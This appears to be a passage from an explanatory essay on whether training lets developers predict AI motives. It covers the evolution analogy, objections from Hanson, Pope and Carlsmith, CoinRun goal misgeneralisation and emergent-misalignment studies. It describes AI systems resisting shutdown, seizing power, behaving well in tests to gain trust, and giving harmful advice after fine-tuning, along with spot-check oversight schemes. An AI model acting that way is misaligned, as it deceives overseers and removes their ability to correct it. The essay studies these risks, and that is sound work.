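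Another reader thought that the example might be wrong and the argument still right. If people do prefer bear fat and don't eat it only because it is expensive, they will switch to it as they become richer and more capable. The alien's prediction would then get better as human options widened, the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But bear fat is surely not the best possible food for the human palate. People who could engineer any food, or alter their own sense of taste, would probably choose something much stranger that the alien would not have guessed.

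Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, is a better example than either food. The economist Robin Hanson mentions it in his review of the book, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* Ice cream contains the fat and sugar the alien expected, while sucralose tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An alien who knew only that evolution had favoured eating energy-rich food would not have predicted it, but might have if it also knew how the sweetness receptors on the tongue work.

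Hanson reads the book as claiming that even if we know how training shaped a mind, we can predict little about what it will want in new situations. He thinks we can probably predict something. One of his readers replied that Yudkowsky means only that we can't reliably predict the details. That weaker claim is much easier to defend, because the alien did predict the general type of food correctly. It is also less alarming, unless the details determine whether a choice is harmful.

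### Differences between evolution and training

The AI researcher Quintin Pope raised a different objection. According to a summary of his post *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, evolution could not punish our ancestors for wanting ice cream because they had none, but developers can punish a system during training for doing things they do not want.

This important difference covers every option that developers can think of and present to the system. For an option that nobody has invented yet, developers are in the same position as evolution. Once the option appears, they can correct the system faster than evolution could, unless its first choice did irreversible harm or took away their ability to correct it.

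The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that natural selection could not have made early humans care about passing on their genes as such, because they had no concept of it. Language models, by contrast, learn from an enormous amount of human writing before developers train them to behave well, so they probably have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from early on. A model can have a concept without being motivated by it, as Carlsmith notes, but having the concept makes the motivation easier to instil.

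### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote the essay, but he was speaking only for himself. He grants much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. He finds it plausible that current methods produce systems with motives strange to us, and that these systems will behave strangely on many realistic but untried inputs. He agrees that this strangeness makes their behaviour in new cases harder to predict. He also accepts that if a system pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible, the result would be roughly worthless to people.

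But he argues that developers do not need systems they could trust to that extent. They need systems that follow instructions and reject options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He illustrates this with two systems, one motivated by honesty and one by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matched honesty throughout training. The second system will probably do something odd in some situation, but that does not mean it will lie in the situations it actually faces, much less try to take over the world. Similarly, two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be trustworthy in an unusual situation.

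Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats. An image classifier can label unfamiliar photographs of cats well enough even if its concept of a cat differs from ours. Searching for the image that it scores as most cat-like is a much harder test, because the search will find images that it wrongly scores highly. Carlsmith thinks that rejecting forbidden actions is more like labelling photographs. Honest people usually rule out dishonest actions and choose among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action.

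A filter of this kind is still more likely to fail when there are more options. Suppose a system wants to make money, and its sense of honesty has a 99 per cent chance of catching each profitable but dishonest plan, independently of the others. With three such plans, the chance that at least one gets past is about 3 per cent. With 1,000, it is above 99.99 per cent, and a system that picks the most profitable plan left may well pick one that should have been caught. Carlsmith recognises this problem, which people in the field call the "nearest unblocked neighbor", and says it is especially serious for a system with very many ways to take over the world.

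This is one reason he asks less of systems of intermediate ability. People can block many of the harmful options open to such a system, so fewer remain for its motives to rule out. People can also still judge most of its work. He hopes systems like these, following instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of the time did, could help make later systems safe. If a few copies went wrong on strange inputs, people could use the others to deal with them.

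Carlsmith calls an input *safe* if harmful behaviour has no real chance of succeeding there, and *dangerous* otherwise. Developers can collect as much evidence as they like on safe inputs, but must then infer how the system will behave on dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to be a huge leap, but Carlsmith thinks it could be small. For example, developers might raise a system's ability only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at its new level before giving it any.

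In the limiting case, overseers would check a random sample of an AI system's ordinary work. The checked and unchecked tasks would then come from the same distribution, and the system might be unable to tell them apart. The unchecked tasks would be dangerous only because nobody reviewed them. This would work for a steady stream of similar tasks, since the standard i.i.d. guarantees would apply. It would not cover a new kind of task or an option the system had just invented.

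Carlsmith does not claim to have shown that good behaviour will carry over easily to new options. More opportunities for power can make seeking it more attractive, and a wider range of options can expose a weakness in the system's refusals. He is also very worried about systems that behave well in tests to gain trust. He still regards relying on strange motives as extremely dangerous for superintelligence, and wants earlier systems to help find an alternative.

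### How much a good record should count

Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often count bad behaviour in unfamiliar cases as evidence while ignoring good behaviour. The complaint is fair, but how much a good record should count depends on what the rival hypothesis predicts.

Suppose a helpful system would misbehave in one in 1,000 ordinary conversations, and a system with strange drives would misbehave in one in 200. After 1,000 good conversations, the odds in favour of the helpful system are about 55 times what they were. But if the strange system behaves differently only when it has options that no ordinary conversation offers, even a million good conversations don't change the odds, just as a million green emeralds didn't change the odds between green and grue.

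Carlsmith is right that the absence of more incidents is evidence against current systems having many odd drives that show up often. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that it is not evidence against drives that would show up only if systems had a wider range of options. But the more they rely on that reply, the less the incidents they list support their view, because those incidents happened with the options systems already have.

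### The agent that ran past the coin

One of the earliest experiments on this question used a simple video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained programs by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward.

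During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran on to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. The researchers called this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

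A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how such a failure can look like partial success. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels where it had been moved. But an agent can hit the coin by accident on its way to the end, and the baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent.

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games. An agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Its training had not made either choice wrong, but it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, following the colour rather than the shape.

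More varied training helped. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of a level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. The maze agent needed more variation, and kept using position as a clue until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

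These experiments with small networks are now mainly of historical interest, but they clearly support the claim about the record, because an agent could do perfectly in training whether it had learned "get the coin" or "go right". They are weaker evidence about how an agent would choose from a wider set of options, because only the coin had moved and the agent had the same moves available. Anyone who had looked at the training levels could also have easily anticipated the failure. As with other shortcuts, a few varied examples corrected it, but only because the researchers knew what to vary.

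### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples, all of insecure computer code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues named this *emergent misalignment*. Other researchers have since produced it in several families of models by training them on bad advice in other subjects, and even on some data that look harmless.

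When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). One explanation is that insecure code with no innocent purpose is evidence about the sort of person who would write it, and that fine-tuning shifts the model towards writing like that person on every subject.

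The 2026 paper tested this idea using the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Bad examples from four unrelated subjects shared a pattern in these numbers, and the pattern existed before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed it throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When they added it to a model that had not been trained on the bad examples, the rate rose to as much as 45.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the behaviour, at least in the model they studied.

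Emergent misalignment seems to be partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning caused broad misalignment but affected the answers to some questions much more than others. They could predict the scores on particular questions from the activations those questions produced before the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should study the whole effect as ordinary generalisation from data, and stop collecting odd examples or describing models as if they were people.

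This kind of misalignment is hard to measure. Domingues and colleagues report that many studies used about fifty questions at most, and some fewer than ten, and that the measured rate depends on which model judges the answers. A model that fine-tuning has merely made less competent can also look misaligned. The researchers therefore tested eight models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice, and left out items on the subject of the fine-tuning. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. However, they fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so they can't say how much of the difference was due to chance. The results from the hundred copies of BERT described earlier suggest that chance could matter here.

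Emergent misalignment is strong evidence for the claim about training. A developer who knew that the fine-tuning data contained only code would have had little reason to expect advice about electrocution. The evidence about wider options is indirect, because the model had no new powers and was still answering ordinary questions in text. Its earlier record stopped being a good guide because further training had changed the model.

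The result also suggests that if bad behaviour spreads from one area to others, good behaviour may too. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, where they call it a minor positive update and expect it to make relatively weak systems more useful. They do not think it helps much with superintelligence. They doubt that whatever a model has learned to treat as "goodness" would still be good if a system pursued it as hard as possible, or that having such a concept means a system will robustly act on it. Carlsmith's distinction between labelling cats and finding the most cat-like image also applies here, and the first doubt matters less for a system that uses its concept of goodness only to rule things out.

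### Conduct that carries over

Domingues and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that good conduct survives a change of task. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, they also fine-tuned comparison models on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. These models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour on the items from other subjects, even though many of those items were designed to provoke it, so narrow training alone did not damage their conduct. But the items came from established tests, and developers may have trained the original models on similar ones, so the items were probably not very new to the models.

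Carlsmith makes the broader claim that developers have used fairly basic methods to produce good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to inputs at least somewhat unlike those in training. He bases this on general experience with chatbots and reports no experiment that measures it. He also cites image classifiers, but they support it less well than he suggests, since they lost accuracy even on Recht and colleagues' close imitation of the ImageNet test set. Carlsmith agrees that an AI capable of catastrophic harm would have to meet a far higher standard than a classifier.

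The high scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that skills can carry over to unfamiliar games, but they are not evidence that aims do, since the agent in CoinRun kept its skills in changed levels and still ran past the coin. A failure of aims does not have to be permanent. *CoinRun* also describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without being told when it had earned a reward. This agent turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

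Carlsmith suggests testing this more directly by training a system on one distribution of options and seeing what it chooses from another. Researchers could train a system to follow instructions while it managed a small budget with a few tools, then give it a larger budget and tools it had never used. If it still followed its instructions after each addition, that would be better evidence about how it would act with wider options than any number of good conversations. Researchers could safely continue only while they could still stop the system and undo its actions.
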